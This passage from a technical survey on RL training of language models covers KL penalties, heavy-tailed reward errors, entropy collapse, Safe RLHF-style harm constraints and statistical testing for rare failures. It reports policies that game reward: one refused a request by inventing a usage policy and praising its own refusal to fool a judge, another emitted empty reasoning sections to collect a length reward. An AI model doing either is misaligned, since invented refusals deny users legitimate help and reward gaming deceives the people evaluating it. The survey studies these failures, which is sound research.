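The penalty would suppress an excellent answer just as strongly if it had the same score and rarity. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change.

Whether the penalty helps can depend on the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overestimated unfamiliar responses, and a policy trained on it did better without the penalty.

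Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the KL penalty failed. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. When a smaller judge scored without reasoning first, the policies trained on it earned higher and higher scores from it, while their scores from the large model began to fall. KL weights between 0.001 and 0.1 did not prevent this.

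Such weights may be too small. With an unscaled reward and β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. The trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model is also hard to control because their training algorithm, GRPO, divides rewards by their spread among the responses to each prompt.

Training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the large model rated highly, but some of these policies had learned to deceive it. One refused the request, claimed the request broke a usage policy it had invented, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by another model. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default, so the result doesn't show whether a strong penalty would have prevented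 the deception.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The meaningless phrase had a fixed error of 5 points. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with no upper limit. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how quickly the probability of a reward above t shrinks as t grows when the reference writes the responses. The reward's distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−kt) with k above 0. They prove that if the distribution is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference is as small as you like.

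Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above a million then have a total probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this to 0.01%, and scales everything else down slightly, changes two quantities:

- The average reward rises by at least 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100.
- The KL divergence is 0.0001 × log(0.0001/10⁻¹²), minus 0.0001 for the other responses, which is about 0.002 nats.

Further into the tail, the same gain requires an even smaller KL divergence. Moving a ten-millionth of the probability to errors above a billion is enough, and the divergence is then less than 0.000003 nats. The sum that defines V in the formula for the best policy is infinite at every β, so there is no best policy.

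The other 99.99% of responses keep the same relative probabilities, so the policy is hardly more useful than the reference despite its enormous reward. Kwa et al. call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

Light-tailed errors prevent this. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), putting 0.01% of the probability on errors above a million would add about 100 nats to the KL divergence, which cancels the whole gain at β = 1. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, reducing the KL weight raises true quality without bound.

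Independence between the reward model's errors and quality is a strong assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right except on middling responses, where its errors have twice the standard deviation of quality. The very highest scores then come from middling responses, so selecting for them returns average quality to where it started. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why quality fell under optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

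The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. In the example, a billion responses sampled from the reference would have about a one in a thousand chance of including an error from the tail. Kwa and colleagues expect that the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training. A designer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. The cap causes trouble only if the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, where it would make an agent indifferent to the largest losses.

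### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 responses written by a language model. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

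Random samples of this size can't reveal one-in-a-billion events, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and add 13 nats of divergence from the reference model. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find sequences with higher scores.

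Later evidence on ordinary responses supports this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer reward model's scores for attempts at competition maths problems. The full distributions were irregular, but the top fifth of the scores fitted a normal curve in all nine additional cases.

A light tail can still contain the wrong responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested six leading reward models and found that correct answers scored higher on average, but that most of the highest-scoring answers may be incorrect. This resembles the example with middling responses, and a KL penalty can't correct it.

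Deliberate attacks can also produce heavy tails in the scores of a reward model that doesn't otherwise seem to have them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to find token sequences, often nonsense, that received high scores from a frozen reward model. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than normal. The attacked model's scores kept rising, while those from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

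### Alternative penalties

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which charges more for large increases in probability:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π(y)^α / π_ref(y)^(α − 1), with α > 1

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. In the example with tail 1/t², raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.01% gives a KL divergence of 0.002 nats and a divergence of about 9.2 nats at α = 2. The value at α = 2 also stays at 9.2 nats for errors above a billion.

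At α = 2, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives responses below the threshold zero probability. An extreme reward therefore has a proportional effect instead of an exponential one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty limits the gain in average reward if the chance of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ above 0. This condition holds for many heavy-tailed rewards, but not when that chance shrinks only as fast as 1/t².

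Experiments comparing KL and Rényi penalties raised the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which kept the ranking of the responses but made the tails of the reward distribution much heavier. With a KL penalty, the policy's scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the scores usually rose and levelled off.

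The comparison has two weaknesses. The heavy tails were artificial, since the original reward model didn't have them. Every penalty also had a weight of 1. Because Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty instead of a better-shaped one.

A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged, sample n responses and return the one with the highest reward. This can't make any response more than n times as likely. With n = 100, an error that had a probability of 10⁻¹² still has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, but each answer takes a hundred times as much computation to produce.

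Another proposal penalises the gradient of the reward, on the theory that a policy is safer where small changes in its parameters hardly affect its reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* objects that this measures how sensitive the reward is, and an insensitive reward can still be wrong.

### Entropy collapse on checkable answers

When a program checks the answers, reward hacking is often less of a concern, but the policy's entropy can fall almost to zero early in training. The model then gives nearly the same response to a prompt every time. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

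Much of the research uses GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.7 and each incorrect one gets −0.6. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that always gives the same response is therefore hard to train further.

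In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO. Its average entropy per token fell from about 0.25 towards zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. It fell just as fast when they made only one update per batch, so reusing old data wasn't the cause.

They explain the drop with an approximation for how an update changes the entropy H at one position in the response:

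change in H ≈ −η · E[ A · (1 − π)² · (log π + H) ]

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and π is the probability of the token. Rewarding a token lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above exp(−H), which is 78% at a position where H is 0.25. Rewarding a less likely token raises it. Most tokens in a sampled response already had a high probability, so training on correct responses mostly lowers the entropy.

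Other explanations fit this formula. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this to tokens that already have a high probability and appear in correct responses, and reports that excluding them from training raised entropy in all three models it tested.

### Remedies and their results

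The best-known remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. PPO and GRPO limit how much one round of updates can change a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise almost to 100%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. Xu and colleagues found that the upper limit mostly held back tokens that would have increased the entropy, which explains why raising it helps.

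With all its changes, *DAPO* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. Adding the higher limit raised the score by only two points, from 36% to 38%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

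A plain entropy bonus is hard to tune in a language model because the model chooses among a very large number of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* that adding such a bonus to GRPO made the entropy explode and the policy unstable. According to a review in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), raising the sampling temperature only delays entropy collapse.

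More recent methods act on selected tokens. Xu and colleagues separately add up the entropy increases and decreases that each batch would cause, then strengthen the updates that raise entropy and weaken those that lower it until the totals match. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, the method halves the decreases and multiplies the increases by 1.5, so that both total 1.5.

In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an entropy bonus mainly at positions where several tokens are plausible, and add a penalty if the entropy there falls below a set share of its initial level. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its results over five maths benchmarks. The table compares PAEC with GRPO and with AER, which adjusts the size of the entropy bonus during training.

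| Method | Majority vote over several responses | Average single response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 17.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| AER | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| PAEC | 41.6 | 32.7 |

The advantage over AER is almost entirely in the majority-vote results. Three of the benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. Solving one more problem in any of them raises the average by 0.7 points, so small differences in the average mean little.

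Entropy is a poor target. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a method that drove entropy close to zero early on still solved 71% of the problems in a standard maths test. With another method, designed to preserve entropy, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses grew to the maximum length and stopped containing a final answer. By then nearly all attempts were failing, so GRPO had almost no training signal.

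### What published recipes do with the KL term

The original GRPO objective includes a KL penalty. *DAPO* removes it, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, and that a program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model. Liu and colleagues also set the penalty's weight to zero, because the penalty didn't improve their results.

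Other teams have kept the KL penalty in some form. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. Cao and colleagues apply it only to tokens with low entropy, where the policy is most at risk of becoming deterministic. These examples suggest that the penalty is now often used as much to stabilise training as to prevent reward hacking, though they are too few and too different to establish a standard practice.

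Checking the answer doesn't rule out reward hacking either. The visual-spatial model learned to leave its reasoning section empty, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it produced extra empty sections.

### Loss of diversity and loss of safety

Entropy collapse makes a model's outputs less diverse, but not necessarily less safe. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 90% of samples and complies in the other 10%. If training makes it deterministic, it may always refuse or always comply, and its entropy is zero either way. The experiments by Xu, Yang, Cao and their colleagues measured accuracy on maths problems, so they give no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

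Collapse could affect reliability less directly, through calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. This matters if a person or program uses that confidence to decide which answers to check.

A KL penalty preserves diversity, including harmful responses, because the best policy under the penalty gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response once in 1,000 samples, and the reward for that response is 5 points lower than for the others. At β = 1, the best policy still gives it about once in 150,000 samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that, once training is close to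 this optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the average return, with the KL penalty counted as part of the return.

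## Limiting harmful outputs when training a language model

A KL penalty keeps a language model close to its reference model, even where the reference model gives harmful responses. To make those responses rarer, developers need a signal that measures harm. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses they prefer overall, and a reward model trained on their choices combines helpfulness and harm in a single score. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored the two separately and put a limit on harm.

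### A reward model and a cost model

Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Workers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

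The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. If r(y) is the score of response y, the model estimates

P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If response y scores 2 points higher than another response, people prefer y 88% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a limit of 0 would be meaningless. The cost model is therefore trained on the safety labels as well as the harmlessness comparisons. Its estimate of the probability that response y is unsafe is σ(c(y)), so a positive cost means that the response is more likely unsafe than safe.

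The cost is therefore partly a measure of certainty that a response is unsafe. An obvious insult and instructions for a weapon could both have a cost of 5, which corresponds to a 99.3% probability of being unsafe. The cost model learns about severity only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for all possible responses, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

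maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ −d

A larger d makes the limit stricter. PPO trains the model on reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier λ follows a moving average of the measured cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to prompts with images, gives the update as

log λ ← log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

With α = 0.1 and λ = 2, λ rises to 2.44 if the average cost is 1 point above the limit and falls to 1.64 if it is 1 point below.

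### The original results

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and ran three rounds of training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added these to the training data. Human raters classed 53.1% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. Human raters and GPT-4 also rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

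The drop is large, but each round introduced new prompts and labels, so the drop can't be attributed to the cost limit alone. Dai and colleagues also note in their 2023 preprint that the method covered only single-turn conversations.

A separate test compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Every fixed weight gave a worse combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier would lead to the same model, because the KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each weight. The weights in the test were far apart (2, 5 and 10, for example), so the test may mainly show that the right weight is hard to guess.

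### Learning from comparisons directly

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduced this to two models. They built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

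r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + V

V is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two responses. That difference then depends only on the policy's probabilities, which DPO adjusts to fit people's choices.

With a cost limit, the policy should maximise r − λc, but nobody has compared responses on that combination. Du and colleagues get around this in two stages. They first use DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives a helpful model, π_help. Solving for the cost then gives

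c(y) = (β/λ) · log(π_help(y)/π(y)) + a constant

The second stage fits this expression to the harmlessness comparisons. This is equivalent to ordinary DPO with the safer response as the preferred one, the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the KL weight. At β = 1 and λ = 2, each extra point of cost makes a response about 7.4 (e²) times less likely relative to the helpful model.

The simplest version keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. It takes little compute and runs on one GPU, but it enforces no limit because the developer has again chosen a penalty instead. A second version continues from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusts λ using a cost model published with Safe RLHF. The extra training took less than an hour on four GPUs.

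On the test set from Safe RLHF's data, both versions did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they did better than every other method compared. These scores came from Safe RLHF's own first-round reward and cost models, which may have favoured its final model.

The convergence proof offers little practical assurance because its error bound grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is extremely large for a language model. The proof also assumes that people provide new safety labels in every round, and its guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds.

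*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not retrain the language model, but balances reward against cost while the model generates a response.

### How safe answers offset harmful ones

In the robot examples, a run without a collision had a cost of 0, so a limit on the average cost also limited the share of runs with a collision. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although half of its responses are unsafe.

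A limit on average cost can allow very harmful responses. If the limit is zero and three quarters of responses have a cost of −10, the remaining quarter can have a cost of 30. Adding cookery questions to the training set lowers the average cost without changing any response to a dangerous request.

Peng and colleagues tested a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer. They therefore replaced each response's cost c with max(c, 0), so that safe responses no longer offset unsafe ones and affect training only through their helpfulness. Unsafe responses also incur a penalty, which resembles the one on excess cost in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* but applies to each response. The number of unsafe responses fell, though they concede that it may be impossible to find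 a model that never gives one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a different objection, that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on average harm. According to *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 paper's method adds a statistical check on held-out data. That check still concerns average harm, so safe answers can offset harmful ones.

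### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu and colleagues compare the new model's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if each of its quantiles is at least as high. Lower costs are better, so the aim is for the reference model's costs to dominate the new model's:

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1

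Here Q(q) is the cost at quantile level q. Equivalently, for every threshold, the new model's cost is no more likely than the reference's to exceed it. The new model's mean cost, CVaR and all other spectral risk measures are then no higher than the reference's. But dominance is a strict condition, and often neither of two models dominates the other.

Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), therefore uses a looser constraint:

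∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The integral adds up the improvements over all the quantiles. The weights w(q) decide which quantiles matter most. Equal weights treat them all alike, while the CVaR version counts only the most costly tenth of responses. One round of training has four steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
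2. The program sorts the costs to estimate the new model's quantiles and compares them with the reference model's. It smooths the comparison so that it can calculate gradients.
3. A policy gradient makes responses more likely if they have a high reward, after the KL penalty, or a cost below the quantiles that RAD is trying to lower.
4. The multiplier rises if the total improvement is less than κ and falls if it is more.

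### What the constraint guarantees

The constraint counts only improvements, so quantiles that get worse do not affect it. Suppose the costs of both models fall into four equal groups, and κ is 10.

| Quarter of responses | Reference cost | New cost | Improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | −10 | −30 | 20 |
| Second | −5 | −20 | 15 |
| Third | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Most harmful | 10 | 30 | 0 |

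With equal weights, the improvement averages 11.25, so the new model meets the constraint even though the cost of its most harmful responses has tripled. The average cost has fallen only from 0 to −6.25, so the model would not meet an ordinary limit of −10 on the average cost.

The unweighted constraint is never stricter than that ordinary limit. The fall in the average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any model that lowers the average by κ must have improvements of at least κ. By the same argument, the CVaR version is no stricter than requiring CVaR to fall by κ, and it guarantees that fall only if no quantile in the worst tenth gets worse.

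Chittepu and colleagues state this condition in their theory and say that the deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges. Their main results report only improvements minus deteriorations, so readers can't tell whether the deteriorations did approach zero. The constraint also does little to correct a deterioration. Apart from the effect of smoothing, a small change at a quantile already worse than the reference doesn't alter the total, so it produces no gradient. Limiting the sum of the deteriorations would enforce dominance more directly.

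Even under true dominance, a lower cost on one prompt can offset a higher cost on another, because RAD pools the costs of all responses. Suppose the reference has a cost of −10 on a harmless question and 5 on a dangerous one, while the new model has costs of 4 and −11. Both of the new model's quantiles are lower, but its answer to the harmless question is now unsafe.

### The 2026 experiment

Chittepu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, using three random seeds per method. The reference model's average cost was close to 0, so they set Safe RLHF's limit at −10 and RAD's κ at 10. Besides the equal and CVaR weights, they tried one weighting that concentrates on costs near the 90% quantile and four that cover all quantiles but give more weight to the higher ones.

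The next table gives the share of responses that the cost model classed as safe, and the results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared each version's responses with Safe RLHF's and could declare a tie. The last column compares each version's helpfulness with Safe RLHF's, according to the reward model.

| Method | Classed as safe | HarmBench, less harmful | HarmBench, more harmful | Helpfulness |
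|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% | Lower |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| RAD, near the 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | Lower |
| RAD, CVaR at 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | Lower |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | Similar |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | Similar |
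| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |

The CVaR version cut the share of unsafe responses from Safe RLHF's 7% to 3%, with little variation between seeds. With equal weights, the share was 8% but varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds, so it is indistinguishable from Safe RLHF's. This is expected mathematically, because the unweighted constraint was no stricter than Safe RLHF's limit. The benefit seems to come more from giving extra weight to responses scored as more harmful than from comparing whole distributions.

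That emphasis gave the CVaR version a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and made it less helpful. The difference in average cost was about 9% of the reduction Safe RLHF had achieved from the starting model. The trade-off was smaller for the power and exponential versions, which were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, with 96% of responses classed as safe.

The cost model that classified the responses was also used in training, so these percentages partly measure how well each method trained the language model to satisfy that cost model. A language model can exploit errors in a cost model just as it can in a reward model. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly. If this one was similarly accurate, its error rate was at least as large as the CVaR version's 4-point lead.

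HarmBench is a better test because it used new prompts and a different judge. On it, the CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF shrank to 3.7 percentage points, and each method's rate varied by 7 or 8 points between seeds. The power version had the clearest lead, at almost 10 points with much less variation. The version that concentrates on the 90% quantile had the lowest share of safe responses among the RAD versions with the first judge, but it beat Safe RLHF on HarmBench.

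The comparison between RAD and Safe RLHF changed the training algorithm as well as the constraint. Safe RLHF used PPO with a critic and the settings from its original paper, while RAD used a simpler policy gradient without a critic. A fairer test of the constraint would train both with the same algorithm and include a version that simply limits CVaR.

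## Testing a trained policy for rare failures

The costs recorded during training come from a policy that keeps changing, so the finished policy must be tested separately. An engineer runs it for many episodes, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

### Rules to settle before the test

The engineer has to define a failure and set the highest acceptable failure rate before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them can easily choose a definition that the policy happens to pass. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used two definitions for simulated cars with a cost limit of 25 per episode. A violation was any episode with a cost above 25, and a catastrophe was any with a cost above 100.

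The test must use the policy exactly as it will run, whether random or deterministic, and include any system around it. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), some robots switch from their normal policy to a specialist policy when a learned risk score exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold on one set of episodes and kept it fixed for the test.

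The test episodes must also be new. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already tuned a system to pass its test, which makes passing without failures less informative. New random seeds don't always produce new episodes. Tetteh and Fleming found that their driving simulator, MetaDrive, mapped every test seed to a scenario from the training pool, so they couldn't test on unseen scenarios.

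### How many clean episodes are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n to be about 3/p

The 3 is −log 0.05, rounded. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean episodes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same requirement for fatal accidents per kilometre driven. Each failure in the test increases the number of episodes needed:

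| Rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A policy has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails on average once in 3,000 episodes meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. The same policy has a 65% chance of passing a test that allows up to two failures in 6,300 episodes.

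The engineer must choose between these plans before testing. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes and the engineer repeats the 3,000-episode test until one run has no failures, the policy has a 51% chance of passing within 14 attempts. Sequential tests, such as those in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) for comparing robot policies, let an engineer check results during testing without invalidating the conclusion.

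The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose an engineer runs 30 episodes on each of 100 layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the robot fails. The 3,000 episodes then contain only 100 independent results, so a test with no failures rules out a failure rate above 3%, not 0.1%.

### Estimating the worst costs

CVaR is harder to estimate than a failure rate. At the 1% level, an estimate from 1,000 episodes is the average cost of the ten worst. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident with a cost of 1,000, and otherwise has a cost of 0. The true CVaR at 1% is 100. The estimate will be 0 in 37% of tests, 100 in another 37%, and 200 or more in the rest.

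One way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) describes for CVaR:

1. Draw 1,000 costs at random from the 1,000 observed, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the CVaR of this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The paper's formula puts the upper end of the interval just below the middle of the results, apparently by mistake. The bootstrap can't account for accidents that never occurred in the test. If the 1,000 episodes included no accident, every new sample drawn from them has a CVaR of 0, so both ends of the interval are also 0.

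Collecting more data may not quickly make estimates of rare failures reliable. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested bootstrap intervals for a probability of around 1 in 100,000. With heavy-tailed data, the intervals missed the true value far too often unless there were at least 10 million samples. Fitting a standard curve to the tail could make the intervals less reliable, because more data narrowed them around a wrong value.

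Other bounds hold whatever the shape of the tail, provided that the cost has a known range. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) gives one by Brown from 2007. For continuously distributed costs between a and b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true CVaR ≤ estimated CVaR + (b − a) · √(5 · log(3/δ) / (τn))

At the 1% level with 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 times the range of costs, so the bound is useless. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range takes about 205,000 episodes. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives bounds that are usually tighter, though its upper bound can be looser than Brown's.

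The rule for clean episodes gives a simpler bound. After 1,000 episodes, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of future episodes will have a cost above the highest observed. If that highest cost is 60 and the largest possible cost is 1,000, CVaR at 1% is at most 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 60 = 342. This bound is still loose, and 300 of the 342 comes from allowing for events too rare for the test to reveal.

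### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training usually saves several versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and picking the one with the best test result makes it look safer than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all fail in 5% of episodes, and an engineer tests each on 100 separate episodes. The lowest failure count among the ten will be about two on average, although the expected count for each checkpoint is five.

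Clean tests are misleading in the same way. If 20 checkpoints each fail on average once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 episodes without a failure. The engineer should either choose a checkpoint using one set of episodes and test it on 3,000 new ones, or correct for having 20 chances to pass, which requires about 6,000 clean episodes for each checkpoint.

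### Variation between training seeds

Test results for one policy may not hold for another policy trained with the same method. This matters if an operator plans to retrain or a researcher claims that the method itself is safe.

An average over seeds can hide a policy that breaks the cost limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 over three seeds for a simulated drone, with a limit of 1. Because costs can't be negative, at least one seed must have had a cost of about twice the limit to produce a spread this large. With six seeds, the cost was 0.74 ± 0.67, again within the limit on average.

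*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how many seeds a reliable comparison needs by training several algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% either side of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed the interval only slightly, and on the hardest tasks it still extended about 30% either side of the mean with 20 seeds. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores.

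Tetteh and Fleming's experiment shows how such variation affects a safety claim. They added a reward bonus to PPO-Lagrangian based on how well each camera image matched descriptions of safe driving. They trained with three seeds on the easy version of MetaDrive, five on the medium and ten on the hard, and tested each final policy on 50 episodes.

| Setting | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, with bonus | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, with bonus |
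|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | −307 | −845 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −794 | −543 |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −653 | −468 |

On the hard version, the catastrophe rate fell by 12.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 21.8. Tetteh and Fleming calculated the interval by resampling whole training runs. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would have given about 6.8 to 17.6, which is too narrow because episodes from the same policy tend to have similar results.

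When they retrained the bonus method with the same settings, its catastrophe rate changed by 7 to 8 points in each version of the task. On the four seeds used in both sets of runs on the hard version, the rate differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the claimed improvement. They conclude that the bonus probably helped on the hard version, but that the size of the effect is uncertain.

The improvement may also come partly from the policy driving less. With the bonus, 28.6% of episodes on the hard version had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. In a racing task from Safety-Gymnasium, no policy completed any of the seven stages, and the policies with lower costs had mostly just travelled less far.

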